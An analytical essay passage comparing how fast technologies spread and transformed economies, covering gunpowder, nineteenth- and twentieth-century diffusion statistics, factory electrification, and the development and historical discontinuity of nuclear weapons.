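| New Zealand | 1769 | 1807 | 520 | 1821 | 14 |

The last column falls from more than a century to 14 years, but the late adopters were getting a better weapon. The Japanese did not have to repeat the work that Chinese and European gunmakers had done since the 1280s, and Māori did not even have to learn to make guns. We should expect such a fall with any technology that improves while it spreads, even if societies absorb new inventions no faster than before.

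### Why some places pulled ahead

By the early 1500s, European guns were better than anyone else's except the Ottomans'. A Chinese manual of 1644 ranked the Ottoman musket first and the European musket second, both well ahead of older Chinese handguns. China invented the gun, and historians have long argued about how it lost the lead.

Chase thinks the enemies a region faced mattered more than how often it fought. China, India and the Middle East worried most about nomads from the steppe and the desert. Steppe nomads fought as mounted archers, had no towns to besiege and could ride out of reach. Early guns were slow to load and awkward on horseback, so they were little use against them, and rulers sensibly spent their money on cavalry. The traditional answer is that Europe was divided into rival states that were always at war, but Chase objects that the other regions able to make guns (the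 Middle East, India and East Asia) were also almost constantly at war, with Japan after 1615 as the main exception.

The pattern fits Chase's argument well. Western Europe and Japan, the two advanced regions with no nomads on their borders, developed guns fastest, followed by Russia and the Ottoman Empire, which had nomads on one side only. But this is a small number of cases, and Chase does not claim that the argument explains everything.

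The Ming wars against the Mongols fit Chase's theory poorly. In 1410 and 1414 the Yongle emperor put his gunners in front of his army to meet Mongol cavalry. An eyewitness to the second battle wrote that the gunners fired four times and the Mongols fled back up the hill. In 1450 an officer, Wang Chun, complained that gunners on the northern frontier now fired haphazardly and urged a return to Yongle's system, in which three ranks took turns to fire and reload. A sixteenth-century military encyclopaedia describes a fight, probably in 1472, in which about 2,000 Ming soldiers caught on a slope beat off Mongol charges with handguns and bows. Noordam concludes that the threat from nomads drove the Chinese to develop volley fire, nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

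So early guns did work against cavalry, at least when the gunners were drilled. They still needed support from other weapons, and in 1424 Yongle ordered strong crossbows placed behind the guns. The drill he had introduced had lapsed by 1450. Conquering nomads was also harder than stopping a charge, because they could simply leave, and Yongle failed to conquer them in five expeditions into the steppe. A weaker version of Chase's claim still holds, which is that guns repaid the expense better against walls and infantry than against nomads.

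Geography also has trouble explaining why Chinese gunmaking surged, stalled and surged again while China's border with the steppe stayed where it was. Andrade explains these changes in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) by arguing that states improve their weapons when they face serious fighting and neglect them when they don't. China was ahead from the 1350s to about 1450. In the late 1400s, Ming armies stopped growing and their methods stopped developing, just as European methods began to improve quickly. Chinese innovation picked up again in the mid-1500s, and Andrade suspects that China stayed ahead overall until the late 1600s. China fell decisively behind later, during a long peace under the Qing dynasty that ended with Britain's attack in 1839.

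There is good evidence for the middle part of this story. Ming officials began to adopt Portuguese guns in the 1510s, as soon as they came across them, and central armories were turning out large batches in the 1520s. In 1522 Chinese artillery played a big part in defeating a Portuguese fleet. By 1560 the general Qi Jiguang was writing instructions for musketeers to fire in turns, more than thirty years before the Dutch reforms that European historians made famous. (Spanish troops may have done something similar in 1522.)

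China's defeat by Japan in 1894–95 is the difficult case for Andrade's argument. China had fought several large wars in the middle of the nineteenth century and rearmed with Western weapons, but it still lost badly. In a review from Reed College, the reviewer points out that the two sides were technologically level and asks how Andrade can blame China's bureaucracy for the defeat if the frequency of war is what counts. Andrade answers, more or less, that several causes operate at once. That is probably true, but it means that frequent war better explains when states tried to improve their weapons than whether they succeeded.

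In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, the economic historian Hoffman (2011) gives another reason to doubt that war is a sufficient cause of innovation. South-east Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth had military rivalries without much innovation. Hoffman compares European politics to a tournament in which rulers spent heavily in the hope of winning territory and glory. They learned from every war and copied whoever had just beaten them. The contestants must be fairly evenly matched, because if one ruler is clearly going to win, the others stop trying, and after a while the winner does too. On this view, a single emperor in China, or a single shogun in Japan after 1600, had much less reason to pay for better guns.

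#### What gun prices show

Hoffman's evidence is the price of weapons, from which he estimates total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour, metal, fuel and equipment combined. Gunmakers left few records of what they used up in making a gun. But where many small workshops compete, the price stays close to the cost. If guns get cheaper relative to wages, iron and wood, the makers must be getting more out of the same inputs. Hoffman's equation is

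ln(*p*/*w*₀) − Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*w*ᵢ/*w*₀) = *a* − *bt* + *u*,

where *p* is the price of the weapon, *w*₀ the skilled wage, *w*ᵢ the price of each other input and *s*ᵢ its share of the cost. The year is *t*, the constant is *a*, and *u* is the error. The productivity growth rate is *b*. He had to guess the cost shares for most weapons, though other reasonable guesses barely changed the results.

| Weapon | Period | Productivity growth (% a year) |
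|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 |
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0 |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 |
| English muskets | 1620–78 | 0.6 |

Productivity in French cannon making grew 0.6% a year for 322 years, which cut the inputs needed for a given weight of cannon to about a seventh. In most large pre-industrial industries, long-run productivity growth was 0.1% a year or less. Some of the gain in cannon making came from replacing bronze with cast iron, which cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram. The Frankfurt gunsmiths learned to use less copper, even though early guns often burst.

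Growth is fastest in the two earliest series. They are short and cover different weapons, so I wouldn't rely on the comparison, but nothing in the figures suggests that improvements in gunmaking sped up over time.

French muskets fit Hoffman's argument poorly. France fought about as much as anyone, but its musket makers show growth statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hoffman replies that prices miss improvements in quality. Successful shots per French infantryman rose tenfold between about 1600 and 1750, from one every five minutes to two a minute. A factor of 2.5 came from replacing pikemen with musketeers once the bayonet had made pikes unnecessary, and a factor of four came from faster loading and fewer misfires. This is a fair defence, but it means that prices are a poor guide to progress in the infantry's main weapon.

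The evidence comparing Europe with Asia is even weaker, because Hoffman could not find enough Asian prices to calculate growth rates. Two Chinese prices, from 1619 and 1630, suggest that muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in England or France, relative to food. Much of that gap exists because food was cheap in China. In silver, the 1619 musket cost about twice as much as an English one, and the 1630 price may be for a special weapon. The direction of trade is better evidence for Hoffman's argument, since guns and gunnery experts went from Europe to Asia and very few came the other way.

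Hoffman's tournament theory and Andrade's theory both hold that states got better at gunpowder warfare by fighting wars. Hoffman also explains why states learned more from some wars than from others, and Andrade's evidence from China shows that a unified empire could catch up within a decade or two when it had to.

### The four measures for gunpowder

| Measure | Gunpowder | Counted from and to |
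|---|---|---|
| Transition interval | 1,050–1,150 years | First formula to the first nuclear weapon |
| Gestation lag | 230–490 years | First formula to fire lances (1132) or guns (1280s) |
| Spread lag | 40–520 years | Oldest surviving gun to use in Europe and New Zealand |
| Transformation lag | 15–125 years | Guns in use to guns decisive, by region |

Apart from New Zealand's spread lag, these figures are lower than iron's, as the popular argument predicts. The comparison slightly favors gunpowder, because its transformation lags end with a single campaign, while iron's ends with a whole empire equipped in bulk. The transition interval would be centuries shorter if it started from the gun instead of the formula.

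The long delay was at the beginning. About 500 to 600 years passed between the first formula and Mu Ying's victory over the elephants, and 550 to 650 before siege guns brought down the towns of Normandy. In that time people had to make the powder stronger, work out that a tube could throw a projectile, and learn to cast barrels that were safe to fire.

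## Steam, electricity and other civilian technologies since 1779

The best evidence that technologies now spread faster than they used to comes from annual statistics on shipping tonnage, rail freight, telephones and electricity output, which economists have collected for well over a hundred countries. These statistics begin with the Industrial Revolution, and the earliest technology in the collections is the mechanised cotton spindle, dated to 1779. The spread of earlier technologies such as iron and guns has to be pieced together from a few dated finds.

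### Reading an adoption date from a curve

Statistics rarely show when a country first used something. A yearbook may start counting telephones decades after the first exchange opened. The economists Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, got around this by working out the adoption date from the shape of the later curve. Simplified, their equation is

ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*) + terms for the country's income,

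where *t* is the year and *T* is the year of adoption. The constant *a* sets the height of the curve, *b* is a steady trend, and *c* determines how strongly the curve bends.

The method depends on the third term, which adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to the growth rate. If *c* is 1, annual growth in use is about 10 percentage points above the trend ten years after adoption, and 2 points above it after fifty years. So if two countries have the same income and the same trend, the one where use is growing faster must have started later. The term reflects the idea that a technology arrives as a series of improved versions. The first few versions a country adopts add a lot to what it can do with the technology, and each later one adds less.

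Comin and Hobijn fitted the equation to American data to find *b* and *c*. They then assumed that both were the same everywhere, so they had to estimate only *a* and *T* for each other country. The number of ships or telephones a country has affects *a* but not the adoption date.

In a draft of the article, Comin and Hobijn (2008) illustrate the method with steam and motor ships. They date American adoption to 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Their dates for other countries are 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan's date is later than Argentina's, even though Japan had more ships, because Japan's curve was steeper.

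The method's date for Japan, 1901, is the year in which a curve of the American shape would have had to start to fit Japan's later tonnage. It is not the year Japan got its first steamer, since Mitsubishi was already running steamships in the 1870s. The curve also fits Japan badly, because the country lost most of its merchant fleet in the Second World War.

Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average lag between invention and adoption was 45 years in the published article and 47 in the draft. In the draft, the lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This rate was nearly the same before and after 1950, so lags began shrinking long before computers or post-war globalisation.

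Comin and Hobijn note that this trend can't continue forever. A straight line with that slope through their averages reaches a lag of zero for technologies invented around 2005.

The gap between early and late adopters also shrank. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa adopted steam and motor ships 24 years later than the average country, but they adopted computers, mobile phones and the internet no more than two years later. Japan was about as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships, but adopted the telephone and electricity sooner than most rich countries. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were often behind Africa on technologies invented before 1950, but kept pace with rich countries on later ones. In each of these Asian economies, the lags shrank around the time incomes took off.

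### WIPO's extension and its regression

WIPO economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this work in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* to cover 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. The average lag is 41 years. The type of technology explains about 44% of the variation in lags, while the country explains only about 14%.

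To measure the trend, Fink and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820).

For an invention of 1820, the formula predicts a lag of e^4.350, or about 77 years. The predicted lag falls by 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves every ln 2 / 0.0111 ≈ 62 years. For an invention of 2022, 202 years later, ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108, which gives a lag of about 8 years. Because the formula uses logarithms, the predicted lag keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

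The table compares the formula with the average lags for some of the technologies. The third column shows how many of the countries with data had a usable estimate.

| Technology | Dated to | Usable estimates | Average lag (years) | Lag from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 25 of 34 | 117 | 122 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 of 63 | 119 | 111 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 38 of 84 | 75 | 73 |
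| Telegraph | 1835 | 29 of 68 | 51 | 66 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 of 139 | 51 | 42 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 of 118 | 49 | 39 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 of 121 | 39 | 38 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 of 118 | 65 | 35 |
| Passenger flights | 1903 | 39 of 96 | 28 | 31 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 of 62 | 56 | 18 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 of 73 | 14 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 of 64 | 14 | 14 |
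| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 of 26 | 37 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 of 45 | 6 | 13 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 23 of 110 | 8 | 12 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 43 of 87 | 7 | 10 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 of 54 | 2 | 10 |

The formula works well for most of the older technologies and for computers and mobile phones, but it is far off for tractors, solar power and electric cars. The year of invention explains 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. That is a lot for a single variable, but the formula can still be wrong by decades.

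### How well the trend holds up

#### Missing estimates

Only 57% of the country-technology pairs (1,275 of 2,233) gave usable results. Fink and colleagues discarded estimates that were statistically imprecise or that put adoption more than ten years before the invention. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, which used similar rules, about nine in ten rejected estimates put adoption too early. Estimates can be too early when the data are noisy, when a civil war or decolonisation has bent the adoption curve the wrong way, or when the records start long after adoption.

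The rule removes impossibly early dates but not dates that are much too late. This probably makes the average lags too long. The bias should be worst where the rule rejected many estimates, as with telephones and railways, and slight for personal computers, where it rejected only one. Some of the apparent speeding-up may therefore come from better records.

#### Lags set by the start of the data

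For tractors, about half of the 86 countries have a lag of exactly 69 years, which puts adoption in 1961. Fertiliser is dated to 1910, and more than half of its countries have a lag of about 51 years, which also leads to 1961. The UN's main international farm statistics begin that year. The equation can't place adoption after the first year of data, since a country that reports tractors must already have them. Many of these estimates seem to have hit that limit, so they are weak evidence of when farmers first bought tractors.

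Electric cars have the same problem, and their starting date is also doubtful. Fink and colleagues count from 1973, when General Motors displayed a prototype city car, but their data begin in 2010. The average lag is 37 years, the same as the gap between those dates, and it hardly differs between countries. Counting from the 1880s, when inventors were already building electric cars, would make the lag well over a century, while counting from the first mass-market models of about 2010 would make it almost nothing.

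The 56-year figure for solar power is easier to defend. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, but solar cells remained too expensive for ordinary electricity supply for decades. Part of the delay was a wait for cheaper cells, so it reflects development as much as spread.

Other energy technologies have also spread slowly. WIPO reports that direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took six decades to reach 1% of its market, whereas nuclear power in France took 20 years. Technologies that need new plants, grids or charging stations take longer to spread than those that run on existing networks, as chatbots do on the internet.

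#### Inventions since 1990

Fink and colleagues find that for inventions since 1990 the lag falls by 5.7% a year, about six times as fast as before. At that rate it halves every 12 years, and an invention of 2022 would take only a year and a half to reach a typical country. But this result is based on 90 estimates, only 12 of them from advanced economies, and all for 2G, 3G and 4G. These are successive versions of one service, and phone companies could put much of the new equipment on masts they already had. So although the result is good evidence about mobile networks, it is weak evidence about technology in general.

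The sample of recent inventions also leaves out those that spread slowly. Data that end in 2023 can't show a lag of more than 14 years for something invented in 2009, and a recent invention that will take fifty years to spread can't be measured yet. Older technologies have had time to show both fast and slow adoption.

#### "15 years"

According to the paper's abstract, lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's results. The only technologies in the sample invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years, or about 5 years together. The average for all thirteen technologies invented since 1950 is 16.5 years, so "post-2000" is probably a mistake for "post-1950".

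#### What is left of the trend

The formula is also unreliable outside the range of the data. When Fink and colleagues fitted it separately to 17 advanced economies and to the rest, lags fell by 0.68% a year in the first group and 1.22% in the second. The two fitted lines cross for technologies invented around 1980. For something invented in 2022, they predict a lag of 8 years in developing economies and 10 in advanced ones, which is hard to believe.

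Still, these problems are unlikely to account for the whole trend. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies, none of which is a 2G, 3G or 4G network, electric car or renewable source. Its trend line, ln(lag) = 4.23 − 0.0106 × (year − 1820), also gives a lag of about 8 years for an invention of 2022. The trend holds within transport, where the lag fell from 119 years for ships to 75 for rail freight, 39 for cars and 28 for passenger flights.

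The times fell less steadily for communications technologies. The telegraph and the telephone each took 51 years, though they were invented four decades apart. The mobile phone took 14 years and the internet 6.

Technologies reach countries faster than they did in the nineteenth century, probably several times faster. The halving time of 62 years is much less certain, and a forecast of 8 years for any one new technology could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, as it is for solar power.

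### Why early arrival did not mean equal use

On a chart of a technology's use over time, late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right, and sparing use shifts it down. Comin and Mestieri estimated both shifts, so they could show that technologies were arriving faster while the gap in use between countries widened.

In an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013), Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lags Britain's by 131 years, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers lags America's by only 11. But after adjusting for these delays and the size of each economy, Indonesia's fleet was about 40% of Britain's, and Vietnam's stock of computers was about 20% of America's.

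In Comin and Mestieri's regressions across all 25 technologies, each year later that a technology was invented lowered its intensity of use outside the West by 0.5% relative to Western levels. By that estimate, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western intensity and one invented in 1983 at about 24%. These are long-run levels after allowing for income, so they don't simply reflect later adoption outside the West.

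Fink and colleagues put the average intensity in developing economies at 53% of the advanced level. That seems too high, because it averages all 1,275 estimates, including 347 from the advanced economies themselves, which average 100% by definition. Without those 347 estimates the figure is about 43%, and one of the paper's regressions gives 44%.

Use varied widely between technologies. Even with the advanced economies included, it averaged only 24% for cars and 28% for telephones, against 86% for spindles. A car needs roads, fuel and repair shops, and a telephone is of little use until other people have one. A cotton mill could import its spindles and work largely by itself. Comin and Mestieri also mention taxes, scarce credit and interest groups that block new methods, though they don't try to measure how much each matters.

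Recent mobile networks are an exception. Fink and colleagues put intensity in developing economies at 110% of the advanced level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. But these figures include everyone living within range of a network, even people without phones. They show that poorer countries built networks quickly, and they are weak evidence of equal use. WIPO also reports that in 2023, 12% of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74% of Europeans.

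Unequal use helps to explain why the faster spread of technologies did not make countries more equal. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, which reproduced about three-quarters of the increase in this ratio. Much of the divergence in the nineteenth century came from technologies reaching non-Western countries late, and much of it in the twentieth came from those countries using them less intensively.

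Poor countries may use less technology because they are poor, and the model allows for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. In the 2013 version, relaxing that assumption cut the share explained from 80% to 67%, so the result holds, though it still depends on the model.

### Factories and electric motors

Even rich countries that adopted early and used a technology heavily could wait decades for large gains. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David (1990) used to explain the delay in gains from computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos.

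The first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%.

Cost was one reason for the delay. Electricity did not become much cheaper for factories until about 1914 to 1917, after utilities had built large central stations and linked them across regions. Owners also had little reason to scrap steam- or water-powered plants that still worked.

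The other reason was the layout of the factories. In a steam-powered mill, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors often just added them to this system. Under group drive, one motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the order of work largely unchanged.

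The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Walls and roofs no longer had to support shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could also stop one machine or rearrange a department without shutting down the whole plant. Firms could do little of this until they put up new buildings, which many did during the investment boom of the 1920s.

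David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It rose 76% in total over those ten years, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

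| Period | Electricity's share of factory power | Growth in manufacturing productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1919 | under 5% to just over 50% | under 1 |
| 1919–29 | just over 50% to nearly 80% | over 5 |

The gains were also widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that electrified more tended to save more capital, which is the most direct evidence that electric motors contributed to the gains.

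#### Objections to David's account

David himself, writing with Wright, calls a purely technological explanation inadequate, because the labour market changed at the same time. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws cut off that supply, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than it had been ten years earlier. Employers had good reason to save labour and to hire more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that this change and electrification reinforced each other, since an electrified plant is easily disrupted and needs reliable staff.

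On this view, the length of the forty-year delay depended on more than electricity itself. The gains might have come later or been smaller without the war and the immigration laws, and they might have come sooner if power had been cheaper before 1914. Because this is one episode in one country, the causes can't be cleanly separated. People who cite forty years as the normal wait for a major technology are relying too heavily on a single case.

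Even the length of the delay is debatable. *Cowboy Capitalism*, a book by Olaf Gersemann quoted in the blog post *Computers, Growth, and Google*, puts it at more than fifty years, counting from Werner von Siemens's invention of his dynamo in 1866. By the measures used for the other technologies here, though, the years from 1866 to 1882 belong to the gestation lag.

Other economists doubt that electricity was as unusual as David's account implies. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology, and found mixed evidence. Electrical patents of the 1920s were broad, but later inventors cited them less often than other patents. This weakens the claim that electricity prompted unusually many further inventions, but it has little bearing on David's account of factory layout.

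### Steam, electricity and personal computers

In the next table, steam dates from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, electricity from the New York power station of 1882, and personal computers from 1973, the date in WIPO's data. The spread lags are WIPO's averages, with railways and ships used as proxies for steam.

| Measure | Steam | Electricity | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition interval (to the next column) | 170 years | 91 years | – |
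| Gestation lag | 69 years, from the discovery of air pressure (1643) | 51 years, from Faraday's experiments (1831) | 26 years, from the transistor (1947) |
| Spread lag | 75–119 years | 49 years | 14 years |
| Transformation lag | about 118 years, to British productivity gains after 1830 | about 40 years, to the American surge of the 1920s | about 22 years, to faster American productivity growth from the mid-1990s |

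Every measure falls from left to right, which is the clearest support so far for the popular argument. The spread lags are the most reliable because they use data from many countries. Each transformation lag comes from one country and depends on its starting date. For example, counting steam from James Watt's improved engine of 1776 cuts its transformation lag from 118 years to 54, not much longer than electricity's.

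## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, while gunpowder and TNT get theirs from chemical reactions. The first nuclear weapons were built sooner after the underlying discovery than steam engines, electric power or personal computers were after theirs. But more than eighty years later, only nine states have them.

### Under seven years from discovery to use

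*The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Segrè, 1989) dates fission's discovery to December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann realised in Berlin that neutrons were splitting uranium atoms. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August, so the gestation lag was six years and eight months. The lag for steam, electricity and the personal computer was between 26 and 69 years.

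Fission could have been discovered earlier. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, which included Segrè, bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the atoms without noticing. Counted from that experiment, the gestation lag is eleven years, still shorter than any of the others.

US spending on the atomic bomb started small and then grew quickly. President Roosevelt's uranium committee first met on 21 October 1939 and received $6,000 for research, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear fission discovered*. The Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb, was spending $138,000 a month in November 1942 and $111 million a month by August 1944, about 800 times as much. Stan Norris quotes these monthly figures from the official history in a comment on a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

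*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces a similar rise in the workforce, which reached 125,310 in mid-1944. Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mostly on paper. Even this figure undercounts the people who took part, because workers kept leaving. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left each month. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

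Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945.

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos (designing and assembling the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water and overheads | 167 | 9% |
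| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

More than four-fifths of the money went to the two sites that made the explosive material. Oak Ridge's three enrichment plants, each using a different method, together cost about $1 billion. Nobody knew which method would work best, so the government paid for all three at once. A peacetime programme would probably have tried them one after another.

Any country with good physicists could work out the physics, and Germany had a head start, but German scientists never came close to a bomb. The Americans had spare industrial capacity and were willing to pay for speed. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, puts the cost at roughly 1% of American output in 1943, spread over a few years, and suggests that much of the money went toward getting the bomb sooner. The sum was enormous for a single weapon but small compared with the cost of the war. By Brookings'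 figures, the United States spent three times as much on tanks.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to that of the American project. Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew that a bomb was possible.

Nuclear weapons programmes move much more slowly in peacetime. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget. The missile it is meant to replace entered service in 1970 and will now stay in use until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. This suggests that the first bomb was developed quickly in large part because of the war, which makes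 it weak evidence that development in general was getting faster.

### Thousands of years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has measured how far the first nuclear bombs departed from earlier progress in explosives. It used relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder has a relative effectiveness of about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s a little under 2. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so its relative effectiveness was about 4,500.

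Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, counts fewer than two doublings in the 1,100 years before the bomb, and then more than eleven at once. With rounded figures, the calculation is

1,100 years / log₂(2 / 0.5) = 550 years per doubling,

log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings,

11.1 × 550 ≈ 6,100 years of progress.

Grace estimated that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. An updated page from Grace's group, AI Impacts, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, gives about 7,000 years. The estimate is still more than 3,000 years if progress is assumed to be linear or if gunpowder is left out.

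The answer is so large partly because chemical explosives had improved so slowly. In a field where performance doubles every two years, as it long did in computing, the same eleven doublings would take only 22 years.

By 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*), another ten doublings in fifteen years. This left little room for further gains, because there is a physical limit to the energy a kilogram of fuel can release. The total explosive power of the American arsenal also peaked in 1960, according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit.

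#### Why there were no feeble first bombs

In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace attributes the jump to a gap between the energy densities of chemical and nuclear materials. A kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules, a kilogram of hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel, stores 142, and a kilogram of uranium stores about 80 million. Almost nothing lies between the chemical and nuclear figures, so moving from one to the other was bound to produce a large jump.

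Grace adds that a weak bomb was hardly possible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to start. One reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear warhead with the force of only about 10 tonnes of TNT. The objection is right about total force, but it doesn't weaken the argument about force per kilogram much, because the warhead weighed roughly 23 kilograms and was still more than 400 times as powerful as TNT for its weight.

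In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) writes that first versions of a technology are usually terrible and calls the bomb the clearest exception. Korzekwa thinks physics only partly explains this. The laser had at least as large an advantage over other light sources as the bomb had over TNT, yet the first laser was not very useful, because its inventor could build a crude one cheaply and improve it later. The bomb's designers had very little fissile material and had to work fast and in secret, so they solved the practical problems before testing anything.

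A critic in the comments replies that what mattered was the energy in the atom, which nobody could have found by extending a trend in explosives. The two explanations are largely compatible. Physics set the size of the jump, and the wartime shortage of material helps explain why nobody first built a bomb too heavy for an aircraft.

### Yield per dollar

Measured by cost, the jump disappears. AI Impacts compared the price of a ton of TNT equivalent from different sources, in 2014 dollars.

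| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,500 |
| First atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| First nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 warheads | $400 |

These estimates are rough, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. The $16,800 figure rests on an anecdote in which a pilot, asked just before take-off, guessed that the Nagasaki bomb had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices cover only the explosive, while the nuclear ones cover whole bombs, so the comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of nuclear weapons. The 2013 plan also included some refurbished warheads. Still, the early bombs were probably not much cheaper than conventional explosives of the same power, and nuclear weapons became much cheaper only later.

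AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar view in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018). He estimates that the bomb took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. That was fast for an economy that doubled every twenty years, but it still took several years.

Some of Christiano's readers think cost per ton is the wrong measure, because armies don't buy explosive power in bulk. One suggests counting the time needed to destroy each target. The bombing of Japan shows why this matters. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. At Hiroshima, one aircraft dropped one bomb, and between 70,000 and 140,000 people had died by the end of the year. The death tolls were of the same order, but the second attack needed far fewer aircraft.

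So the choice of measure depends on the question. Cost is the better guide to how much destruction a country could afford in 1945. For a government worried about a surprise attack, force per kilogram matters more, because it determines how many bombers or missiles have to get through. (Broader indices of lethality, which include such things as range and rate of fire, produce different answers again.)

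### How unusual such jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for similar jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, from the height of buildings to chess programs. It measured the size of a jump, or discontinuity, as the number of years by which a new result came ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if a record of 600 had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

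Twenty of the 38 trends jumped more than ten years ahead at least once, and fifteen jumped more than a hundred years ahead. Many of these trends were too noisy for a jump to mean much, and the group found only ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

The ten discontinuities in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) include nuclear weapons, an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. Some famous inventions are not among them. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and Whitney's cotton gin was at most 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend.

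The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its rates are upper limits. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend in the all-time height record, a larger jump than the bomb's, because hardly anyone had built higher than the pyramids for over four thousand years.

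Jumps were much more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance or value. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they brought a huge jump in force per kilogram but none in cost. The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump.

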